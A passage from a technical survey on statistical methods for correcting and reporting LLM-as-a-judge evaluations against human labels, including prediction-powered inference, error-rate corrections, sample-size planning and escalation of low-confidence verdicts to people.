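The benefit is harder to see when the judges are already good as a group. On 20 Chatbot Arena systems with ten judges, the slopes raised the rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues count as a correction, but its strength (0.728) is practically the same as that of Claude v1 in second place (0.725). In the pool of eight, the rank correlation with a reference ranking rose from 0.83 to 0.92. That reference ranking was produced by applying the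 same weighted method to the full data, so the comparison favours the method.

Qian and colleagues tested eight small open-weight judges, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on the summaries in SummEval. The table shows their rank correlation with human scores, averaged over four criteria.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All eight judges, average probabilities | 0.452 |
| All eight judges, Bradley–Terry model | 0.494 |
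| All eight judges, Bradley–Terry model with slopes | 0.505 |
| Gemma 2 9B alone, Bradley–Terry model | 0.504 |

Most of the improvement came from fitting a Bradley–Terry model, and adding the judges' slopes contributed about 0.01. The whole panel did no better than its best member, but the method is still useful for an evaluator who has no labels and doesn't know which judge is best. The slopes correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge agreed with people, although this estimate is based on only eight judges.

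They correlated even more strongly, at 0.90, with how rarely a judge's verdicts formed cycles. The slope therefore mostly measures consistency. Xu and colleagues warn that it shows how sharply a judge follows the model's learned ranking, not whether that ranking is correct. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a similar model and accordingly describes its latent score as "a preference shared by the judge panel", not as quality.

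These methods therefore cannot detect an error that all the judges share. Suppose ten model judges overrate long replies and an eleventh does not. The fitted strengths will reflect a mixture of quality and length, because ten of the eleven judges respond to both. Those ten get steep slopes, while the eleventh, the only judge without the bias, fits the ranking worst and so counts least. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without true labels, nobody can tell a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

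*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which answer A to a coding question is correct but terse, and answer B is polished but contains a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers A 62% of the time, while two general-purpose judges prefer it 15% of the time. Pooling their verdicts equally gives A a win rate of 31%, and collecting more verdicts only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Slopes don't correct this, because a positive slope can weaken a judge's preference but not reverse it.

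Yu and colleagues propose a method that adds terms for systematic disagreement between judges. It would report that the panel as a whole prefers B and that the expert prefers A. An evaluator would then know there is a conflict to look into, but would need other information to identify the expert. If all three judges missed the bug, there would be no disagreement to report.

*CARE* (2026) tries to separate quality from shared biases without labels by looking for several common patterns in the judges' scores. One version treats the dominant pattern as quality. This is reasonable for a varied panel, but it would seem to fail in the worst case, where the judges share a stronger preference for something like length than for quality.

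Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten model judges had an average correlation of 0.21. Ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5). Errors were more strongly correlated among highly accurate frontier models, even those from different providers. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, a difference that looked significant stopped being significant once the researchers accounted for shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the best single judge outperformed the panel of nine.

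Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that the judges share. The support company's 100 shared pairs are already such a set. If the company adds more model judges, it should run each of them on those pairs and count the pairs where they all contradict the staff.

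## Correcting model-judge results with a human-labelled sample

Bridge and ANCHOR try to explain why a model judge's verdicts differ from people's. An evaluator who only needs one average, pass rate or win rate can correct it without explaining the difference. One common method uses the judge's error rates, and another uses the gap between human and model judgements on the human-labelled sample.

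### Correcting by error rates

Suppose the company's model judge passes or fails each reply on its own. Let θ be the share of replies that people would pass, and p the share that the judge passes. The judge's true positive rate, q1, is the share of good replies that it passes. Its true negative rate, q0, is the share of bad replies that it fails. The judge's passes include both good replies and some bad ones:

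p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges. If the judge passes 70% of replies, with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, the corrected pass rate is 0.40/0.60, or 66.7%. As a check, out of 100 replies the judge passes 90% of the 66.7 good ones (60) and 30% of the 33.3 bad ones (10), for a total of 70.

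With these error rates, the raw pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. A system with a true rate of 30% gets a raw rate of 48%, and one with a true rate of 95% gets 87%. The judge therefore shrinks the gap between the two systems from 65 points to 39.

The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Dividing by J restores the true gap, but it also enlarges every sampling error. Suppose the staff label 100 replies, 67 of them good, and the judge labels another 1,000. The corrected pass rate then has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The staff's 100 labels alone give 67% with a standard error of 4.7, so the company would do better to ignore the judge. Much of the error in the corrected rate comes from estimating q0 on only 33 bad replies, which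 gives q0 a standard error of 8 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using the human labels alone. If q0 and q1 are equal and judge verdicts are unlimited, both must exceed about 85% when the true pass rate is 50%, and about 89% when it is 80%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

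The correction removes bias. Lee and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes on 10% of the pairs, and it brought the average error in six systems' win rates close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not require the judge's error rates. It takes the judge's average score on the unlabelled outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge scores (human minus judge) on the labelled ones.

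For example, a model judge compares systems A and B on 10,000 unlabelled pairs and prefers B in 62% of them. People and the judge both compare another 500 pairs, drawn at random from the same source:

| | Judge prefers B | Judge prefers A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer B | 225 | 50 | 275 |
| People prefer A | 75 | 150 | 225 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 500 |

On these 500 pairs, B's win rate is 60% according to the judge and 55% according to people, and the two agree on 75% of pairs. The judge overstates B's win rate by 5 points, so subtracting 5 points from 62% gives a corrected win rate of 57%.

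The corrected result has a standard error of about 2.3 points, compared with 2.2 for the 55% from the human verdicts alone, so the 10,000 judge verdicts have not made the estimate more precise. This is because the gap between the human and judge verdicts is itself noisy. It is +1 or −1 on the quarter of pairs where people and the judge disagree, and 0 on the rest, which gives it a variance of 0.2475 per pair, the same as the variance of the human verdicts (0.55 × 0.45). The corrected result also includes the judge's own sampling error, which makes its standard error slightly larger.

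A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and gives the judge only partial weight:

θ = people's result on labelled pairs + λ × (judge's result on unlabelled pairs − judge's result on labelled pairs)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 applies the full correction. The best value can be calculated from the table. People prefer B in 75% of the pairs where the judge prefers B (225 of 300), and in 25% of those where it prefers A (50 of 200). The difference, 0.50, measures how strongly the judge's verdict predicts the human one. Multiplying it by the unlabelled share of all pairs, 10,000/10,500, gives λ = 0.48. The estimate is then 55% + 0.48 × 2%, or 56%, with a standard error of 1.95 points. Reaching that precision without the judge would take about 650 human labels.

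The next table adds the correction by error rates, using q1 = 225/275 and q0 = 150/225.

| Method | Win rate for B | Standard error | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62.0% | 0.5 points | None, because it is biased |
| People alone | 55.0% | 2.2 points | 500 |
| Correction by error rates | 59.1% | 4.0 points | 150 |
| Full prediction-powered correction | 57.0% | 2.3 points | 480 |
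| Weighted prediction-powered correction | 56.0% | 1.95 points | 650 |

The same data produce win rates from 55% to 59%, so an evaluator should choose the method before seeing the results.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this order holds in general for yes-or-no verdicts. In large samples, the correction by error rates is less precise than the full prediction-powered correction unless the judge is perfect. No method that uses only the verdicts is more precise than the weighted version.

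### Why correlation governs the gain

The human result on 500 pairs differs from the truth partly because of which pairs happened to be sampled. The judge's verdicts can be used to estimate some of this sampling error. In the example, the judge preferred B in 60% of the labelled pairs and 62% of the others, so the labelled pairs were probably a little unfavourable to B. How far to adjust the human result depends on how closely human verdicts follow the judge's. If they are unrelated, the 2-point difference gives no information about human preferences, and the best weight for it is zero.

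With unlimited judge verdicts, m human labels are worth

m / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between human and model judgements of the same outputs. The correlation in the example is 0.49, so the 500 labels could be worth at most 660. The 10,000 verdicts have already brought them to 650, and a million more would add the equivalent of ten labels.

| Correlation | Value of 100 human labels |
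|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

When both judges prefer each system about equally often, the correlation is close to Cohen's kappa. A judge with a kappa of 0.22, the median in Han and Kim's study, would add only as much information as 5% more human labels would. Prediction-powered inference never assumes that the judge's errors cancel out, so it is safe but gains little from a weak judge.

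A consistent bias does not reduce the gain. If a judge scores every output 10 points too high, the extra 10 points appear in its results on both the labelled and unlabelled outputs, and subtracting one from the other removes them. Errors that vary from output to output do lower the correlation. Noise in the human labels lowers it too, so even an excellent judge may correlate poorly with a single hurried staff member.

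In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests a rule of thumb based on simulations: a judge is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, using the judge is equivalent to having about 67% more human labels. The example's 0.24 lies between the two limits, which seems right for a gain of 30%. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels.

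Large numbers of verdicts don't make up for a weak judge, as von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues found in *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve documents before answering a question. They used a Bayesian model to combine 200 human-labelled answers from Apertus 8B with 5,000 that only GPT-4o-mini had labelled. Adding the GPT-4o-mini labels narrowed the 95% interval for the share of correct answers from 12.5 points to 11.5. They also estimated how often the system behaved properly, by answering correctly when it had found the right documents and declining to answer when it had not. That interval narrowed from 9.4 points to 8.0, and the average error barely changed. Judging by the widths, the 5,000 extra labels were worth about 35 human-labelled answers for the first measure and 75 for the second.

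GPT-4o-mini passed 88% of the correct answers but also 43% of the wrong ones, so it passed 57% of all answers although only 30% were correct. A correction removes that overestimate but doesn't identify which passes were mistakes, and only about 47% of the answers that passed were correct. These rates imply a correlation of 0.42 between the judge's verdicts and actual correctness. With that correlation, the formula for the weighted correction predicts an interval of 11.4 points, almost exactly what the Bayesian model produced.

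Xu and Sun (2026) note in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* that the gains from the weighted version are often small in practice. A judge may agree closely with people on some outputs and poorly on others, and a single weight averages over both. To increase the gains, they suggest using the judge's verdicts only where it agrees well with people. Suppose the company's judge agrees well with the staff on billing questions but does no better than chance on technical ones. The company can leave out the judge's verdicts on technical questions in both the labelled and the unlabelled set. The result stays unbiased because both sets are treated the same way, and the random verdicts no longer dilute the useful ones. The company should choose the groups in advance, since searching 100 labels for a group where the judge does well will usually find one by luck.

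### A test on Chatbot Arena

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues tested the corrections on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They used battles between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (493 battles), Gemini 2.5 Pro (414) and Qwen3-235B (494). GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same battles. For each rival, the researchers kept the human votes on a random 10% of battles and hid the rest. They estimated Claude's win rate from those 41 to 49 votes and the judge's verdicts, then checked whether a 90% confidence interval contained the win rate in the full set of votes. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

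| Method | Intervals containing the true win rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0% to nearly 100% | Not comparable |
| Correction by error rates | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| Full prediction-powered correction | Slightly over 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| Weighted prediction-powered correction | About 90% | 27 to 30 points |

Without a correction, whether an interval contained the true win rate depended on luck. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2's intervals nearly always contained it, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. Against Qwen3-235B, neither judge's intervals ever did. Users preferred Claude in 45.1% of the battles against Qwen3-235B, but both judges would have named Claude the winner. In one labelled sample, GPT-4o-mini had a true positive rate of 0.70 and a true negative rate of 0.44, which would turn 45.1% into about 62%. GPT-5.2's rates were 0.64 and 0.50, which would give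 about 56%.

All three corrections fixed this, but an interval 76 points wide is useless. J was between 0.14 and 0.46 in the labelled samples, and dividing by such small, uncertain values produces very wide intervals. In the researchers' simulations, when a judge's true positive and true negative rates were both 60%, dividing by J gave intervals about ten times as wide as the weighted method did.

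The comparison does not include an estimate from the human votes alone. By a simple calculation, 41 to 49 votes give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the weighted correction seems to have been no more precise than using only the human votes. The test is good evidence that the correction protects an evaluator from a biased judge, but not that using these two judges saved any human work.

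### Reusing labels from another batch or system

The prediction-powered estimates above are unbiased because people labelled a random sample of the same outputs. A company that already has labels from last month or from another system may want to reuse them to save money.

Suppose staff labelled an earlier batch of replies, of which 80% were good. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, the judge passed 78%, so the correction is +2 points. In this month's batch only 50% are good, and the judge passes 60%. Prediction-powered inference with the old correction gives 62%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected result. The error-rate formula gives (0.60 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 50%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, and it is their main argument for using error rates despite the wider intervals.

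The argument depends on the judge's error rates staying the same, and they often don't. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports that using error rates from a full test set overcorrects the results on easier subsets, where the judge makes fewer mistakes. More seriously, a judge's error rates can differ between the systems being compared.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, distinguishes *shared calibration*, which applies the error rates measured on one system to both, from *system-specific calibration*, which labels outputs from each. When the rates are shared, the corrected difference between systems A and B simplifies to:

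θ_A − θ_B = (p_A − p_B) / J

As long as J is positive, the correction can't change which system is ahead. If the judge has the order wrong, the correction widens the wrong system's lead.

This happened in a comparison of Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each system's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate according to the answer key, which served as the truth in place of human labels. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

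| Method | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Error rates, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Error rates, system-specific | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Weighted prediction-powered, system-specific | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The shared correction used Qwen's error rates for both systems, so it counted this gap as a difference in accuracy and then divided it by a J of 0.38.

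Even the weighted correction overstated Gemma's lead. J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09, so the estimate relied almost entirely on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma's lead may have been larger by chance.

This example is probably more extreme than most because the judges assessed the reasoning, while the answer key recorded only the final choice. If Gemma often reached the right answer with incomplete reasoning, some of the judges' "errors" were reasonable assessments of that reasoning.

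Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system, and the difference between the two, before sharing error rates between them. In biology, the difference in J was −0.29 with Mistral Large, and its confidence interval excluded zero. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind, depending on the judge, when the true difference was 0.3 points. Both of these score intervals excluded zero. The weighted correction with system-specific labels came within about 1 point of the true difference. Finding no clear difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing error rates in a close comparison. The check also requires labelled outputs from both systems, which offsets much of the labelling that sharing would save.

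A judge's error rates can also change between versions of the same system. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied three judges on 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, with software tests as the reference. Using the old version's error rates to correct the new version's results raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges accepted failed code more often when a more capable agent had written it, perhaps because its failures look more like correct solutions. If this holds elsewhere, correcting with old error rates will tend to make upgrades look better than they are.

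Li recommends labelling both versions' current outputs on the same tasks and directly correcting the judge's estimate of the difference between them. This is safer but saves little labelling. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5%, roughly the effect of labelling nine more tasks. Two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has few differences to detect.

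The support company's 100 shared pairs contain replies from both systems, so their labels are suitable for comparing A with B. If the company replaces B with C, it needs new labels that compare A with C.

### Average scores

For scores, the weighted formula works with averages in place of win rates. The best weight is the slope of a regression of human scores on the judge's, multiplied by the unlabelled share of the outputs:

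λ = ρ × (standard deviation of human scores / standard deviation of judge's scores) × unlabelled share

Suppose the staff score 100 replies at an average of 3.6. The judge averages 4.3 on the same replies and 4.4 on the other 900. The standard deviations are 1.0 for the staff and 0.8 for the judge, and the correlation is 0.6. The weight is 0.6 × 1.0/0.8 × 0.9, or 0.675, and the corrected average is 3.6 + 0.675 × 0.1, or 3.67. The standard error falls from 0.10 to 0.082, which is as precise as using about 148 staff scores alone. The staff and the judge don't need to use the same scale, because the slope converts one to the other.

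Using a single slope assumes that each step on the judge's scale corresponds to the same change in human score. If people score outputs the judge graded 3 and 4 almost the same, but score those it graded 5 much higher, the correction stays unbiased but loses precision. An evaluator with enough labels can instead use the average human score for each judge grade as the prediction. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, this gave narrower intervals than a single slope when the steps were unequal, and intervals of the same width when they were equal. With 100 labels, some grades may have only three or four human scores, so the slope is safer.

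Correcting scores by error rates takes far more data because the evaluator has to estimate how often the judge gives each grade for each human grade. On a 5-point scale, that means 20 separate rates. Lee and colleagues simulated a 6-point scale with 1,000 outputs and 200 labels. The judge put 312 outputs in the fourth category when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced this to about 265. In the third category, the true number was 300, and the correction changed the judge's count from 322 to 280, so a count that was 22 too high became 20 too low.

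The same method works for comparisons with ties if each tie counts as half a win. The result stays unbiased even if the judge calls more ties than people do.

The simplest way to compare two systems, A and B, on scores is to subtract A's score from B's on each question and correct the average difference. Arawjo warns that high agreement between the judge and humans is not a reason to skip the correction. With several common measures of agreement on numeric scores, raw judge scores were most likely to produce a false positive when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a precise judge's scores have little random noise to mask a small bias, so with enough outputs the bias itself becomes statistically significant. Arawjo's software, evalstats, includes corrected versions of nine common statistical tests.

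### What to report

Fiedler gives a checklist for evaluations with model judges. Combined with the points above, it comes to the following:

- The quantity estimated, whether it describes one system or a comparison, and whether it is raw or corrected (and by which method).
- The number of labelled and unlabelled outputs, and how the evaluator chose which to label.
- Whether the labels come from every system in the comparison.
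- The judge's true positive rate, true negative rate and J, with confidence intervals. For a comparison of separately judged systems, these should appear for each system, along with the difference in J.
- The correlation between human and model judgements.
- A confidence interval for the result, and the sources of uncertainty it covers. It should include the labelled sample, and for comparisons it should keep the outputs for each prompt together.
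- The result from the human labels alone.

How outputs are chosen for human labelling matters because most prediction-powered methods assume that the choice does not depend on earlier verdicts, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

Fiedler also asks evaluators to weaken their claims when J is low or differs between systems, instead of looking for a method that gives a better result. Reporting the human-only result helps readers check those claims. In the win-rate example, the report could say that people prefer B in an estimated 56% of pairs (95% interval 52% to 60%), based on 500 random human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts with a correlation of 0.49, and that the human labels alone give 55% (51% to 59%). Readers can then see that the evidence for B comes mainly from the human labels.

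## Deciding how many human judgements to collect, and where

The number of staff votes a company needs depends mainly on how small a difference it wants to detect. 100 staff votes combined with a model judge can give about as much information as 130 staff votes alone, which is little help if the company needs 800.

### How many comparisons a difference takes

Let δ be the distance between system B's true win rate and 50%, so that a win rate of 60% gives δ = 0.10. Suppose the company uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the systems are equal. It also wants 80% *power*, an 80% chance of a significant result when the difference is real. The number of independent comparisons it needs is about:

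n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²) = 1.96 / δ²

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, and n is about 2.63/δ².

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49 | 66 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 52% | 4,905 | 6,567 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many labelled pairs. With 100 pairs, the company has an 80% chance of detecting B's lead only if people prefer B at least 64% of the time. If B's true win rate is 52%, even staff votes on all 1,000 questions would be far too few to detect its lead reliably.

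The formula counts only votes with a winner, so if staff call ties on 20% of pairs, the company needs 245 votes instead of 196. It also assumes independent votes, but the company learns less from three votes on one pair of replies than from three votes on different pairs. Adding model verdicts through prediction-powered inference reduces the number of human votes needed. With a correlation of 0.5 between the judge and the staff, 196 falls to about 147 and 4,905 to about 3,680.

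### What real preference data look like

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* applied this formula to 34 pairs of systems on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 votes each, leaving out ties. In the median pair, the better system won 82% of the time, so 26 votes would give 90% power. But in six of the 34 pairs, the win rate was within 10 points of 50%. The median among those six was about 57%, which requires about 500 votes for the same power. The share of such close pairs was 14% in a dataset of generated images and 41% in one of generated code.

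These shares probably understate the problem for a company comparing two versions of one product. According to the paper, pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes, and two versions of a support assistant are likely to differ less than two random chatbots.

The paper also argues that a fixed set of curated prompts, such as MT-Bench, makes differences easier to detect, but its own figures hardly support this. On MT-Bench, the better system's median win rate was 78.5%, lower than on Chatbot Arena, and a slightly higher share of pairs were close (three of 15). The paper attributes the claimed advantage to preferences varying 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. But almost every Chatbot Arena prompt received only one vote, so this calculation counts disagreement between voters as variation between prompts.

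The advice to run a pilot of 30 to 100 votes first also needs care, because a pilot that small can't settle the size of the full study. In the paper's example, B wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so δ is 0.06 and the full study needs 731 votes. But the 95% confidence interval for that pilot runs from 42% to 70%. If the true rate is 70%, 66 votes are enough, and if it is 50%, no number is enough because there is no difference to detect. A pilot can still reveal a large difference or a confusing instruction. To set the number of votes, it is safer for the company to decide how large a lead for B would justify replacing system A and calculate from that.

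Optimizing how judgements are divided among prompt types usually doesn't help either. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* proves that when the difference between two systems is spread thinly over many types of prompt, no allocation does much better than sampling each type in proportion to how common it is. If the difference is concentrated in a few types, a small first round of judgements can find them and a second round can focus on them, which makes it easier to show that the systems differ. To say which system is better overall, the evaluator still has to weight each type by its real share of prompts.

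### Passing doubtful cases to people

When each verdict has to be right, the model judge can pass low-confidence cases to people, as in the clinical-trial study described earlier. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set the confidence threshold so that the verdicts accepted from the judge come with a guarantee.

The evaluator needs a human-labelled sample and a limit on disagreement, say 10%. The confidence threshold starts high, so that only the judge's most confident verdicts are accepted, and the evaluator lowers it step by step. At each step, the evaluator counts how often the accepted verdicts differ from the human labels and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. The final threshold is the last one before the bound exceeds 10%. With 90% probability over the choice of labelled sample, people will agree with at least 90% of the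 accepted verdicts on new pairs.

The bound is strict for small samples. If a threshold accepts 100 labelled pairs, at most five of the judge's verdicts may contradict the human labels. If it accepts 50, only one may contradict them. A threshold that accepts fewer than 22 pairs can't pass, even with perfect agreement. With 100 labels, the support company could therefore easily fail to certify a judge that agrees with staff on 95% of its confident verdicts. Jung and colleagues used 500 labels in their main experiments.

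The judge can keep more pairs when its confidence better predicts agreement with people. GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident. On chat responses from AlpacaEval, it agreed with people 72% of the time, and its probabilities differed from its accuracy by 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues reduced this gap to 9.5 points with a method called Simulated Annotators, which runs the judge five times, each time with five example verdicts from a different person in the prompt, and averages the probabilities. Imitating people explains only a small part of the gain, since the gap still fell to 11.3 points when the examples had random verdicts.

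They also chained three judges. Mistral 7B judged each pair first and passed the pairs it was unsure about to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which passed those it was unsure about to GPT-4 Turbo. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement, the chain judged 63% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair alone, it agreed with users on about 78% of them. These models are out of date, but the procedure works with any judge.

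The pairs that the chain skipped were harder for people too. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five votes per pair, an average of 82% of voters sided with the majority on skipped pairs, compared with 90% on accepted ones. A single staff vote on an escalated pair is therefore less reliable than usual, so the company may want to collect two or three.

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, point out that the method assumes that disagreement falls as confidence rises, which may not hold in practice. They train a separate confidence estimator to rank the verdicts better.

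### Newer guarantees

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages the judge's probabilities over both orders of the outputs, much as *TrustJudge* does, and treats a verdict as doubtful when the average is close to 50%. With a 10% error limit, judges from Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3.1 70B kept 43% to 58% of Chatbot Arena pairs, with an error rate just under 10% on those pairs, compared with 20% to 25% without a threshold. The test used 1,000 labelled pairs, excluded ties, and needed access to the judge's probabilities.

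SCOPE allows nine errors in 100 accepted labels, where Trust or Escalate allows five, because SCOPE's guarantee is weaker. It keeps the error rate within 10% only on average over all the labelled samples the evaluator might have drawn. With the one sample actually drawn, the true error rate may well be higher. Trust or Escalate is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who will set the threshold only once.

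*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second threshold. A fast model labels the easiest items, a slower reasoning model labels the middle group, and people label the rest. The evaluator draws items for human labelling with a known probability, estimates the error for each combination of thresholds, and picks the cheapest combination whose upper bound on error stays below the limit.

HyPAC's error limit applies to all labels, including the human ones, which count as correct. If people label 40% of items and the models get 8% of the others wrong, the overall error is 4.8%. A 5% limit in HyPAC is therefore looser than a 5% limit on accepted model verdicts alone.

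Zeng and colleagues report that HyPAC cut labelling costs by 78.5% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with two versions of Qwen3 4B and a 5% error limit. On four other benchmarks, the saving was between 46% and 86%. The average error stayed below the limit on every benchmark.

A company can't infer much about its real costs from the percentages. The benchmarks used answer keys in place of people, and the calculation sets the cost of an expert's answer equal to that of generating 32,768 tokens. A person's time usually costs far more than generating that many tokens with a small model. The real saving would then be close to the share of items that never reach a person, minus the cost of the labels needed to set the thresholds, which the reported figures leave out. Counting every human label as correct is also harder to defend for preferences, which have no answer key.

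When there are more than two outputs to choose from, *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first narrows them to a shortlist that probably contains the one people would prefer. The method picks a winner only if it can certify the choice. Otherwise, a person could choose from the shortlist, which is quicker than reading every output.

### Why labels from hard cases mislead

Limiting the model judge's error rate doesn't guarantee an accurate win rate. Suppose the judge is confident on 600 of the company's 1,000 pairs and doubtful on 400. Staff would prefer B on 390 of the confident pairs (65%) and 180 of the doubtful ones (45%), so B's true win rate is 57%. The judge stays within a 10% error limit on the confident pairs, but all 60 of its errors favour A. Combining its verdicts on those pairs with staff verdicts on the other 400 gives B a measured win rate of 51%.

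If the staff label only doubtful pairs, their labels can't reveal this bias. On their own, those labels also give B a win rate of 45%, which makes it look like the worse system. A judge that is right on 90% of confident pairs and 60% of doubtful ones would appear to be right only 60% of the time, even though its overall accuracy is 78%.

The simplest repair is a separate random sample, as in the earlier example of 70 random and 30 doubtful pairs. The other is to give every pair a known chance of reaching staff and weight each label by one divided by that chance. Suppose the company sends staff half of the doubtful pairs and a tenth of the confident ones:

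| | Labels | Staff prefer B | Weight | Weighted votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful pairs | 200 | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| Confident pairs | 60 | 39 | 10 | 390 |
| Total | 260 | 129 | | 570 of 1,000 |

The raw labels give B 49.6%, and the weighted labels recover the true 57%. Weighting cannot correct a design in which some pairs had no chance of being sent to staff.

Weighting raises the standard error to about 4 percentage points, compared with about 3 if the 260 labels had been spread evenly over all the pairs. Each confident label stands for ten pairs, so chance variation in those 60 votes has a large effect on the estimate. A company that only wants to rank two systems has little reason to favour doubtful pairs this strongly.

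### Auditing until the result is precise enough

In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) work out how strongly to favour particular items for human labelling. Model judges assess every item, and their method, AAELI, goes through the items one at a time, setting the chance that a person also labels each one. That chance never falls to zero, and weighting each human label by its inverse keeps the estimate unbiased. The model judgements for all items reduce the variance, as in prediction-powered inference.

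The probability of sending an item to a human should be proportional to the standard deviation of the human label, given everything known about the item beforehand. If there is a 90% chance, given that information, that staff will prefer output B, the standard deviation is 0.30 (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1). If the chance is 60%, it is 0.49. The 60% pair should therefore go to staff only about 1.6 times as often as the 90% pair.

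Choosing where to collect human judgements requires predicting when people are uncertain, and a model judge's uncertainty is a poor substitute. In simulated data, choosing items by the model judges' average uncertainty did about as well as choosing at random, and choosing items on which the judges disagreed did markedly worse. AAELI uses earlier human labels to learn when people are uncertain, and it needed about 10% fewer labels than random auditing.

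AAELI also lets the evaluator check the result after every label and stop when it is precise enough. An ordinary test doesn't allow this. If the company runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on two equal systems after every 200 votes, up to 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. AAELI's intervals are wider, so that, with 95% probability, they all contain the true value.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, with GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the cheap judges. The table gives the average number of human labels needed for an interval 0.10 wide (10 percentage points for a rate). The last column gives the number needed without a model judge, using a simple random sample whose size is fixed in advance.

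| Quantity estimated | AAELI | Best rival that allows early stopping | Fixed random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with Chatbot Arena users | 870 | 1,100 | 360 |
| Average political leaning of news articles (AllSides) | 483 | 566 | 385 at most |
| Share of headlines containing misinformation (Misinfo) | 616 | 742 | 380 |

AAELI needed 15% to 21% fewer labels than the best competing method. But because it allows stopping at any time, it needed more than twice as many labels on Chatbot Arena as a plain sample of fixed size. The method suits teams that monitor a service's results continuously and can't say in advance when they will have enough labels. The support company can choose the number of labels beforehand and wait until its staff have finished.

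### Choosing which systems people compare

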